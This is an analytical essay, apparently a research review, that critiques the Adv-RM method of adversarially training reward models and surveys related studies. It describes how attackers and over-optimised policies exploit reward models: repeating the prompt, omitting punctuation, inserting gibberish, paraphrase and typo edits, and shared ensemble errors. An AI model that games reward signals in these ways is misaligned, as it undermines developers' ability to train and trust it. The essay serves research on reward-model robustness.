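All 50 attacks on Skywork succeeded, and the paper gives a standard error of zero. The formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ always gives zero when the observed rate $p$ is 1, however small the sample. If the true success rate were $q$, the chance of 50 successes in 50 attacks would be $q^{50}$, which is about 0.5% when $q$ is 90% and about 4.5% when $q$ is 94%. The result therefore makes a true rate below about 94% unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the attack never fails.

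That calculation also treats the 50 responses as independent. If the attacker used the same trick on every prompt, the annotators mostly confirmed 50 times that the trick produces bad responses.

### What did the attackers write?

Each target reward model had a different weakness. Skywork 27B could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded some long responses that contained gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B gave unexpectedly high scores to responses without punctuation.

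Some of these faults are more serious than others. Repeating the prompt gives the reader no new information, which would explain why the annotators confirmed every attack on Skywork. An unpunctuated answer can still contain the right information, and a long answer with a few lines of gibberish may be more useful than a short, vague one. Some of the disagreement among judges could reflect how much weight each gives to presentation. These differences matter for training a reward model because a mildly flawed response is a less certain negative example than one with no useful content.

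It is also unclear how many different weaknesses the attackers found. Bukharin and colleagues describe one for each target and do not count or classify the rest. They suspect that the adversarial data is "not very diverse". The attacker's reward does not encourage variety, so once a trick works on most prompts, reinforcement learning makes it more common and does little to push the attacker toward others. A success rate of 100% shows that the attacker can find a successful response for nearly every prompt, but those responses could exploit one weakness or many.

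The weaknesses seem specific to each reward model. Attacks made for one model transferred weakly in pairs that included Skywork and not at all between the two Nemotron models. Adversarial responses made for one reward model may therefore be of little use for testing another.

### Would an ordinary policy write such responses?

Correcting these faults matters most if a policy would otherwise exploit them. The over-optimised policies provide the closest test of whether one would. On the public reward models, the team trained these policies for 240 steps, again three times the best number, and human judges confirmed only 18% to 24% of the resulting attacks. If policies readily discovered the weaknesses that Adv-RM finds, these rates should be higher.

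This is unsurprising because Adv-RM's attacker earns most of its reward by lowering the second reward model's score, while an ordinary policy gains nothing from a low score on another reward model. The attacker's responses also need only an above-average score from the target, whereas an ordinary policy moves towards the highest scores it can reach. Suppose that an unpunctuated answer scores one point above average and a good answer scores two. Both are overrepresented in the ideal policy for RLHF, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the good answer gains another factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Training would strongly push the policy to drop its punctuation only if doing so scored better than the alternatives.

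Some of the faults that Adv-RM finds may be real errors in the reward model that ordinary training would never exploit. But 240 steps is not a very long run, and a policy trained for longer or with a weaker KL penalty might stray further. Bukharin and colleagues do not report checking ordinary policies for the faults that the attackers found. This check would be easy to automate for faults such as a missing full stop or a repeated prompt, and it would be more informative than another success rate.

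### Are newer reward models still vulnerable?

All three public targets date from 2024. Developers have since trained reward models on far more data. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series of 2025, for example, used 26 million preference pairs. The later tests use different attacks, so they don't measure Adv-RM's success rate on these newer models, but they do show that reward models with high benchmark accuracy can still make large errors.

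Some reward models change their rankings when the wording or layout changes slightly. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the pairs in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks, that should not change how the two responses rank. All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, and many of the edits pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. Neither the models that output a score nor the language models prompted to choose between two responses were clearly more robust. An updated version of the Skywork model that Adv-RM attacked reversed its preference on one pair after only a few words changed.

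In RewardBench's mathematics questions, correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, and incorrect ones always put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original accuracy evidently came from recognising the layout. A high benchmark rank was also a poor predictor of robustness, since the best of the seven score-producing models lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. Every model was tested on the same edits, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks trained against a particular model to do more damage.

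*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a more targeted version of the same test, which uses the reward model's gradients to find the words that most affect the score and then has GPT-4o rephrase them until the ranking flips. Another test adds text to both answers, warning that the better one may be harmful and calling the worse one helpful and safe. The paper treats both changes as preserving meaning. This seems reasonable for a careful paraphrase but less so for the warnings, since a person might well think less of an answer labeled as misleading.

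A different approach is to deliberately add a flaw to a sound response, so that nobody has to guess which response is worse. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, partly from an existing set. For the new pairs, two lawyers drafted or revised legal questions and sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to contain one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs.

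Some results were much worse than the averages. One model with 3 billion parameters preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time when the flaw was the removal of necessary caveats. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 had the highest average, ahead of the two newer Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the test. Within the InternLM2 family, going from 1.8 to 20 billion parameters raised the average from 70% to 80%, but a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model did better than both InternLM2 models.

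GPT-5-mini wrote these flaws without access to the target reward model's scores. Liu and colleagues' error rates of 16% to 32% are therefore a kind of baseline for how often a reward model overrates a bad answer that nobody has optimised against it. An attacker that can see the scores should succeed considerably more often.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2 models with an automatic search instead of a trained attacker. The search started with 100 prompts for which the models had correctly scored the rejected responses below the chosen one. It made small edits to a rejected response, kept the highest-scoring versions, and repeated this for up to 512 rounds. An attack succeeded if the edited response outscored the chosen one.

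| Skywork-Reward-V2 model | Random typos and word edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Fluent word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust, and the largest was about as easy to attack as the smallest. The random edits are perhaps the most worrying, because they need no access to the model's gradients and can hardly turn a bad response into a good one. The fluent swaps, which a second language model proposed, have the highest success rates in the table, but those rates are also the least certain. After a hundred or so replacements, a response may mean something quite different, and some of the changes could be improvements.

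Tamber and colleagues also found that a small search for attacks can make a model look much safer than it is. Against a model that ranks search results, which they had trained to resist random edits, the attack success rate was 9% with a modest search and 78% with a larger one. TextFooler may therefore be a stronger attack on reward models than Bukharin and colleagues' results suggest, because they gave it only 50 or 100 attempts per prompt (the paper gives both figures). A longer search might have narrowed the gap with Adv-RM, at least under the standard criterion.

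The most extreme failures come from nonsense text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that scores highly. Their main target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Nearly all of the nonsense responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random text scored very low, so the reward model overrates only particular kinds of nonsense, which a search can find.

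An ordinary policy is unlikely to start writing such text, because it begins with fluent answers and the KL penalty discourages it from moving so far away. The nonsense is an even less realistic example of what a policy would exploit than Adv-RM's unpunctuated answers. But anyone can see that the responses are bad, so Zhang, Huo and colleagues didn't need a second reward model to identify them. This wouldn't work for an attacker that writes readable answers, which may not be obviously bad.

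## Can a second reward model be trusted to say that a response is bad?

Adv-RM treats a very low score from the second reward model as a sign that a response is bad. Bukharin and colleagues argue that strong disagreement between reward models suggests a response is out-of-distribution, and that such a response is probably bad because it departs from the good responses in the preference data. The resulting labels seem to be right most of the time, but the method misses any error that both reward models make, and it can use a good but unusual response as a negative example.

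### Does disagreement mean that a response is bad?

Reward models also disagree about ordinary responses. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) uses RewardBench to compare ten reward models trained under identical conditions. For the better response in each pair, the median variance of their scores ranged from 3.8 on chat prompts to 5.1 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about two points. Some of this variance exists because the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary. But the models also disagreed about which response was better, though less so on reasoning questions.

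Disagreement between reward models is a weak sign of error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned groups of reward models to judge summaries and measured each group's errors against a model trained on the full set of human comparisons. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. When they used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label, the resulting reward model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They suspect that the reward models were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from the same language model.

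The second step, inferring that an unfamiliar response is bad, fails for responses that are unusual but good. Suppose a user asks whether every prime number is odd, and the response is "No, 2 is prime and even." If nearly all the preferred answers in the training data are several paragraphs long, this one is out-of-distribution, but it is correct and complete. A second reward model that had learned to favour length might score it very low, while a target reward model without that bias scored it above average. Adv-RM would then keep it as an adversarial response.

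Reward models differ in their length biases, so two of them could disagree about a correct answer because of its length alone. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct solutions to school maths problems, in a short version averaging 171 words and a wordy one averaging 477. An older model preferred the correct solution to a wrong answer more often when the solution was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length.

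### The correlation experiment

Bukharin and colleagues tested the link between disagreement and quality in their synthetic setting, using two reward models that differed only in random seed and the gold reward as the measure of quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 for the starting policy's responses, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. It was −0.70 for the attacker's responses, so greater disagreement usually meant lower quality.

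It is slightly unclear what they measured. The paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the weighted difference $R_1 - \lambda R_2$. Read literally, the figures refer to the weighted difference, but that is hard to square with the first result. Suppose both reward models have scores with a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of $r$ with the gold reward $G$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. Then

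$$\text{corr}(R_1 - \lambda R_2,\; G) = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,r}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2-2\lambda\rho}}$$

At $\lambda = 10$, a correlation of −0.05 requires $r$ to be between 0.05 and 0.06 for any $\rho$ from 0 to 1. Each reward model would then be almost useless at predicting the gold reward of ordinary responses, even though both learned from the gold model's labels. Arbitrary differences in score between prompts could weaken the correlation, but probably not by that much. At $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives zero, which is close to the reported figure. The reported figure therefore makes more sense if the experiment measured plain disagreement.

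On that reading, the signal fails on ordinary responses because both scores contain an estimate of the same quality. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of that estimate and leaves the difference between their errors.

For the attacker's responses, the gap between the two reward models' scores is large, but the target's score is not unusual. Bukharin and colleagues checked that the target's scores were similar on the two sets of responses, so a large gap must come from a very low score by the second model. An error of ordinary size will rarely lower a good response's score that much, so poor quality is the likelier explanation.

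A wider range of quality also raises the correlation between the second reward model's score and true quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.95. If the quality of ordinary responses has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation is about 0.3. If the quality of the attacker's responses has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation rises to about 0.9, even though the reward model's errors are just as large. In practice, the errors would probably grow on unfamiliar text, so the correlation would rise less.

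### How much of the −0.70 is built in?

The attack's perfect success rate needs careful interpretation because training pushed the attacker towards responses that the second reward model scores low, and that model approximates the gold model.

Optimising against a reward model tends to exploit its errors, whether the aim is to raise the score or lower it. The attacker could therefore have found good responses that the second reward model underrates, which would have made the correlation weak. The correlation was −0.70, which suggests that the attacker didn't mainly find such responses.

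But the gold reward cannot reveal errors that the second reward model inherited from the gold model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in *Helping or Herding?*. They evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a general language model that had not seen that data, and the evaluation with the general model showed more reward hacking. Human judgments are therefore better evidence for Adv-RM's labels than this correlation.

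### What the attacker's reward can't distinguish

Splitting each score into parts shows which mistakes the attacker can make. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response, $c$ an error that both reward models share, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the errors specific to each:

$$R_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad R_2 = q + c + u_2$$

The plain difference is $u_1 - u_2$, which contains neither the quality nor the shared error. At $\lambda = 10$, the weighted difference is

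$$R_1 - 10R_2 = -9q - 9c + u_1 - 10u_2$$

A one-point drop in quality earns the attacker 9 more points, but it also lowers the target's score by a point, which makes the threshold harder to clear. If only the second reward model's score drops by a point, because it underrates the response, the attacker earns 10 more points and the target's score stays the same. The formula therefore doesn't favor a bad response over a good one that the second reward model underrates. If the answer about prime numbers scored 1 with the target and −2 with the second reward model, it would earn 21 points, the same as a terrible response with those scores.

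Which kind of response the attacker finds then depends on which is easier to write. There are presumably many more ways to write a bad response than to write a good one that a competent reward model scores two standard deviations below average. The human judgments fit this, but the balance could change as the attacks become less crude, because a blunt or unconventional answer may not be bad, while one that repeats the prompt obviously is.

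### Errors that both reward models share

If both reward models overrate a response, $c$ is positive, and each point of shared error lowers the attacker's reward by 9 points. Training therefore steers the attacker away from such errors. It steers an ordinary policy toward them, because a shared error raises the target's score like any other error. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss adversarial responses that every reward model rates highly.

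No method that uses only the two scores would fix this, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any quantity that varies from response to response to the true quality, and subtracting it from the shared error, leaves every score unchanged. The scores are therefore equally consistent with a good response that the models rate correctly and a bad one that they all overrate. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the errors.

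Shared errors are common in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against groups of five reward models and found five kinds of reward hacking that every model in the group rewarded. In one case, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the preference data but roughly half of the policy's responses after training, both with the whole group and with three of its members alone. In another, summaries doubled in length. The team's explanation is that disagreement within a group tends to reflect uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An unfamiliar response can therefore produce very little disagreement, which undermines the first step of Adv-RM's inference.

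Fein and colleagues found a more worrying shared error. All five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly over the same answer with an admission of uncertainty. If developers used any two of these models as the target and the second reward model, the attacker would get little reward for writing confident falsehoods, even though a policy might learn to write them.

### Which second reward model is best?

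Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how to choose a second reward model. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, all 25 had similar accuracy.

The differences appeared under optimisation. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, which raised its own average score by 2.2 points. The gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 76% as large when scored by those with a different pretraining seed. Two reward models with the same pretraining chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two with different pretraining. Shared pretraining evidently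 makes reward models overrate more of the same responses.

By this standard, the synthetic test of Adv-RM uses a poor second reward model, because it differs from the target only in its random seed. The attack still found many errors specific to the target. But errors that come from Llama's pretraining or the preference data would tend to appear in both models, so the attack would miss them.

The attacks on public reward models use more varied pairs. For Skywork 27B, which is built on Google's Gemma, the second reward model is NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron 70B. This is the only pair known to come from different developers, and the only one in which people confirmed every attack. Llama-Nemotron 70B is also the second reward model for Nemotron 340B, another NVIDIA model. When Llama-Nemotron 70B is the target, the second reward model is an in-house one that the paper doesn't describe. People confirmed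 fewer attacks in the last two cases, but three targets are too few to separate the effect of the second reward model from that of the target.

Using a different base model has a drawback as well. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports consistent differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, even when they were trained on the same preference data. If the target is built on Gemma and the second model on Llama, an attacker could earn reward from responses that express values the Gemma model scores higher than the Llama model does. Retraining on those responses would move the target towards Llama's values without making it more accurate. This mostly seems not to have happened in the attacks on Skywork, since the weakness Bukharin and colleagues describe is repetition of the prompt.

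Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after controlling for developer and architecture. These models were answering questions rather than scoring responses, so the figures may not apply to reward models.

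Experiments with models acting as judges provide similar evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on maths problems to raise the average verdict of four language models from different families, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept improving.

### What if the second reward model is simply better?

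If the second reward model is more accurate than the target, the attacker can improve the target by finding responses on which the two disagree. Retraining on those responses moves the target's scores closer to the second model's. This could be useful when the second model is too slow or expensive to run throughout RLHF. But developers could also have the second model label ordinary responses, so the attacker is worth using only if the responses it finds improve the target more.

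The method doesn't need the second reward model to be more accurate than the first. In the synthetic test, the two models should be about equally accurate, yet the attack succeeded on every test prompt. The better reason to use the method is that two equally accurate models can correct each other where their errors are independent.

Even a much better model passes on its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Afrin and Shihab describe another problem with using a stronger judge to measure the errors that reward models share. If the judge overrates a response by one point, every reward model in the comparison appears to underrate it by one point, which looks exactly like a shared mistake.

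Two measures of quality can together establish that a response is bad, provided that their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the reward models. An exact check of the answer combined with a separate judge comes closer to meeting this condition than two similar language models do, but no exact check exists for most open-ended prompts.

### If a fifth of the labels are wrong

Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the preference data. In each pair, the rejected response comes from the attacker, and the chosen response comes from the starting policy and has an above-average score from the target reward model. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, about 800 pairs would correct real errors, and about 200 would train the reward model to mark down acceptable responses.

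The 200 wrong pairs may have a disproportionate influence on training. In every adversarial pair, the original target scored the rejected response higher. A new reward model trained mostly on the same data will tend to do the same, so these pairs will weigh heavily in training. A pair whose rejected response scores two points higher affects the scores about 7.4 times as strongly as a pair whose chosen response scores two points higher. This extra weight helps the model learn from the 800 correct labels, but it also makes the 200 wrong ones more harmful.

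An error rate of a fifth is not unusual for preference datasets, which may contain over 20% noisy labels according to *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025). Reward models also tolerate random noise fairly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising 25% of the labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench only from 84.3% to 80.4%.

However, accuracy can understate the damage from swapped labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained with a growing share of them. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the average gap between chosen and rejected scores shrank much faster. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for one model and 33% for a larger one. A smaller gap gives the policy a weaker signal, unless developers reduce the KL penalty to compensate.

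The attacker's mistakes are unlikely to be random. If the second reward model underrates short answers, the attacker can earn reward on many prompts by writing short answers. Most of the 200 wrong pairs could then train the first reward model to underrate short answers too.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that a few patterned errors by a judge can train a model to withhold answers it knows. Yue and Vance trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another language model judging the answers. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that one model answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions outside the training set. With a more lenient judge's verdicts, changing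 only those 12 from accepted to rejected raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem.

Using several judges offered little protection against wrong rejections, because when one of four judges from different developers rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too. The experiment trained a policy directly on the judges' verdicts, and a reward model trained on pairs of responses may generalise differently. Still, errors of the same kind could do far more harm than an equal number of scattered errors.

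The human success rates give only a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. At face value, the 79% rate for Nemotron 340B implies that about 210 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, but the sample is small, so the number could be anywhere from about 120 to 340. Pairs that the annotators marked as similar in quality presumably count as failed attacks. The paper doesn't separate them from pairs in which the rejected response is clearly better, which are more harmful in training.

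The responses that people judged also differ from the training data, which was filtered from the attacker's entire run. People judged attacks on the three public reward models, but the team retrained its own 8-billion-parameter reward models. The paper reports no human check of the pairs used to retrain them.

Having people judge 100 of the 1,000 pairs would take little effort. If they found 20 mislabelled, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 12% to 28%. Reading those 20 pairs would also show whether the mistakes had something in common, such as short answers, which matters at least as much as the error rate.

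## Does training on the attacker's responses improve the reward model and RLHF?

Retraining a reward model on the attacker's responses makes it much harder to attack in the same way. A policy can train against the retrained model for two to three times as long before its answers become worse than they were at the start. The best policy reached during training is only slightly better, at least in the synthetic setting, and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench barely changes. A later study got modest RLHF gains by training reward models on typos, word swaps and other automatic edits, so it isn't clear that developers need a trained attacker.

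### From adversarial responses to preference pairs

In each adversarial pair, Bukharin and colleagues mark an above-average response from the starting policy as chosen and the attacker's response as rejected. The target reward model scores the rejected response higher, so it ranks every pair incorrectly unless the attacker's response was actually better.

Suppose the target reward model scores the chosen response 1 and the adversarial response 3, which gives the pair a Bradley–Terry loss of 2.13. If the retrained model scores them 1 and −1, the loss falls to 0.13. The loss would also fall to 0.13 if the adversarial response stayed at 3 and the chosen response rose to 5. In both cases, the adversarial response ends up two points behind, and the policy's training depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare.

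The above-average condition keeps poor responses from becoming the chosen response in a pair. But it relies on the target's scores, which the attack has shown can be wrong. Such errors hardly matter when the rejected response is gibberish, but if it only lacks punctuation, an overrated response from the starting policy could well be worse than the rejected one.

The reward model could also learn a shortcut, because every chosen response in these pairs comes from the starting policy and every rejected one comes from the attacker. It could lower its loss by recognising the starting policy's style, without learning what is wrong with the attacker's responses. It would then keep a policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty does, and would give lower scores to good answers in an unfamiliar style. Bukharin and colleagues don't report a test for this. A simple check would be whether scores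 for good answers from an unrelated language model fall after retraining.

### How many pairs, and how many rounds?

The team adds the roughly 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch. The result is a hardened reward model, meaning one trained on adversarial responses. The team then trains a new attacker against it, adds the new pairs to the existing data, and retrains the reward model from scratch. Keeping the old pairs should stop the reward model from relearning a fault that an earlier round corrected.

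With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the attack success rate fell each round. Bukharin and colleagues report that the attack no longer worked after two rounds, so they stopped there. The policies trained with these reward models also did best after two rounds, and further rounds added very little.

A failed attack does not prove that the target reward model is robust. The attacker can only find errors that the second reward model exposes, so it may fail because the target has come to agree with the second model, even where both are wrong. The attacker might also succeed with longer training or different settings, just as a larger search succeeded against the search-ranking model that had seemed robust.

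Researchers have also tested the hardened reward models only against the kind of attack used in training. Tamber and colleagues criticise the Adv-RM experiments for omitting standard attacks, such as word swaps. Zhang, Huo and colleagues point out that Adv-RM's attacker produces only text that a language model would write, so the training data is unlikely to include the non-linguistic strings that their own search found.

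In the synthetic setting, about 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best final policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial responses are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. That is plausible, but adding pairs also adds wrong labels and strengthens any tendency to favour the starting policy's style, which could also explain the decline. Training several attackers from different seeds and taking a share of the 1,000 pairs from each would help separate these explanations. If lack of variety is the problem, the mixed set should work better than 1,000 pairs from one attacker, and adding more pairs should become useful.

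### Is the RewardBench gain real?

RewardBench measures whether hardening has damaged the reward model's judgment of ordinary responses. The overall score is the plain average of four sections.

| Section | Ordinary training | Adv-RM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.21% | 96.09% | −1.12 |
| Chat-Hard | 61.18% | 64.04% | +2.86 |
| Safety | 85.41% | 85.14% | −0.27 |
| Reasoning | 89.38% | 90.70% | +1.32 |
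| Overall | 83.29% | 83.99% | +0.70 |

The changes in Chat, Safety and Reasoning almost cancel out, so the overall gain comes from Chat-Hard, whose pairs are difficult to tell apart. The percentages are consistent with 358 pairs in Chat and 456 in Chat-Hard. If those sizes are right, the hardened model ranked 13 more Chat-Hard pairs correctly and four fewer Chat pairs.

A gain of 13 pairs could easily be chance. Both models answered the same 456 pairs, so the test depends on the number of pairs, $d$, on which they disagreed. If neither model was better, the net difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d}$, and a difference of 13 would pass the usual 95% test only if $d$ was below about 44, or roughly one pair in ten. Bukharin and colleagues don't report $d$, but two reward models could easily disagree at least that often on pairs that they both find hard.

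The team also evaluated the reward models on RewardBench every ten training steps and used the scores to choose which checkpoint to keep. Each reported score may therefore be the best of several noisy ones, and the paper gives no results from repeated training runs, so the gain of 0.70 points is not good evidence that the hardened model is more accurate. The results do suggest that 1,000 adversarial pairs cause no large loss of accuracy, even though some of the labels are probably wrong.

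Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared several checkpoints of the same judge and found that the most accurate one does not necessarily produce the best policy. Testing the hardened reward models in RLHF is therefore more informative than measuring their benchmark accuracy.

### The RLHF comparison

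In both RLHF tests, the team trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and evaluated them without human judges. In the synthetic test, they measured quality with the gold reward and repeated each run with three random seeds. In the other test, they used reward models trained on the human comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference. The judges for that test were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the reward model Llama-Nemotron 70B, on 128 held-out prompts.

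The team compared Adv-RM with ordinary RLHF and three other methods. The first averages the scores of several reward models. The second subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from that average, so a response gets less reward when the models disagree about it. The third, RRM, adds responses from other prompts to the reward model's training data.

The two ensemble methods can use the same information as Adv-RM, which is the disagreement between reward models. Suppose an adversarial response scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second reward model. The mean is −0.5, and subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to −2. These low scores would discourage the policy from writing such a response, even though nobody had trained an attacker to find it. However, disagreement barely predicts the quality of ordinary responses, so Bukharin and colleagues expect the penalty to add noise to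 most of training. Adv-RM uses disagreement only where it is extreme, and developers run only one reward model during RLHF.

In the synthetic setting, the Adv-RM policies did at least as well as all the alternatives. They showed very little reward hacking, and their responses did not become much longer. Their best gold reward was only slightly higher than the best from other methods, and most of the benefit came later in training, when other policies were getting worse.

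With human preference data, Adv-RM gave the most stable training. Its policies stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as those from ordinary RLHF. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that training can continue for three times as many steps without reward hacking. Staying better than the starting policy doesn't establish this, because a policy can decline from its peak for some time before it falls below its starting point.

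The choice of judges also leaves some doubt. Bukharin and colleagues don't identify the second reward model for this test. If they used Llama-Nemotron 70B, as they did in two of the attacks on public reward models, one of the three judges was also used to help label the adversarial data. The other two are language models, whose judgments of whether an attack had succeeded sometimes differed sharply from people's.

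### RRM and the value of obviously wrong answers

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) was a strong competitor that needs no attacker. It addresses the problem that a reward model can rank many pairs correctly without considering the prompt. For example, if 80% of chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, a model that always prefers the longer response will be right 80% of the time. The same can happen with bold text, lists or a stock opening phrase.

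To address this, they mix responses from different prompts. For each prompt, they combine its own two responses with four from two other randomly selected examples. Pairing each of the prompt's own responses with each off-topic one gives eight new pairs, in which the on-topic response always wins. The off-topic responses can also form six pairs among themselves, which count as ties. A long, well-formatted response that answers the wrong question now loses to any on-topic response, so length and formatting become less useful for predicting the winner.

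These labels don't require a second reward model. They are based on the assumption that even the rejected response to a prompt is better than a response to some other prompt, which is nearly always true. Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so the team scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those whose predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

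Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy on Chat-Hard rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, far too large a gain to be due to chance, but accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The team then trained policies on pairs labelled by the reward model, using direct preference optimization, which does not involve reinforcement learning. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while the average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723.

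RRM, which trains on off-topic responses, performed well in Bukharin and colleagues' RLHF tests, even though they had found that their target already ranked such responses correctly. Some of the benefit of adversarial training may therefore come from training on any bad response that looks good on the surface, even if it wasn't chosen to exploit the target's particular faults.

Bukharin and colleagues report that Adv-RM's training was still much more stable than RRM's and needed far less added data. They tried RRM with added data two, three and five times the size of the original set, while Adv-RM adds about 1,000 pairs at a time. They suggest combining the methods but report no results from doing so. The combination would be worth trying because RRM discourages reliance on features that appear across many responses, while the attacker searches for whatever errors remain.

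### What is left for a developer who stops early?

If developers could measure quality exactly, they could use ordinary RLHF, evaluate the policy regularly and keep the best checkpoint. Judging by the synthetic results, this would give nearly all the benefit of training on the attacker's responses. The ordinary policies peaked after about 50 steps in the synthetic setting and 80 steps with human preference data, so stopping early would also save computation.

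In practice, the peak in quality is hard to locate. With 128 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so a judge could miss a decline of several points. Bukharin and colleagues also note that human evaluation is expensive and that small faults can go undetected. With a hardened reward model, stopping at the wrong time does less harm because quality changes more slowly after the peak. A hardened reward model may also help with kinds of prompt on which the policy gets worse while its average quality is still improving, since stopping at the peak of the average does not prevent those declines.

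A change to the reward model can raise a policy's peak performance but leave it worse off later in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. With a judge that had extra training in judging, the policy peaked at 803 Elo (a rating based on wins in pairwise comparisons) but had dropped to 501 by step 460. With the original judge, the policy had a lower peak but was at 542 by the same step. Whether the extra training helped therefore depends on when the developer stopped training the policy. Adv-RM helps mainly late in training, so a developer who can reliably find the peak has the least to gain from it.

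### Where the 672 GPU-hours go

Bukharin and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF takes 224 hours on A100 graphics processors and that Adv-RM with two rounds takes 672. They don't break down the larger total, but it matches the following count.

| Item | Hours each | Ordinary RLHF | Adv-RM, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 32 | 1 × 32 = 32 | 3 × 32 = 96 |
| Attacker | 192 | 0 | 2 × 192 = 384 |
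| Policy | 192 | 1 × 192 = 192 | 1 × 192 = 192 |
| **Total** | | **224** | **672** |

The three reward models are the original and one from each round. This count leaves out the second reward model, which would add 32 hours if developers had to train one. It also leaves out a further attack on the final reward model to confirm that the attack no longer works, which would take another attacker and another 192 hours.

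The extra 448 hours would be enough to train 14 more ordinary reward models or do two more policy runs with different KL penalties. The ensemble results suggest that more reward models would be a worse use of the time. The paper doesn't compare Adv-RM with a wider search over KL penalties, which also controls how far a policy strays but takes less compute.

Adv-RM seems to add proportionally less training time for developers who use one reward model many times. They train the attackers and the extra reward models only once, so ten policy runs would take 1,952 hours with ordinary training and 2,400 with Adv-RM, an increase of 23%. But developers who collect new preference data and train a new reward model for each release may have to repeat the attacks, since attacks on one reward model transfer poorly to others.

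### Can simple edits replace the attacker?

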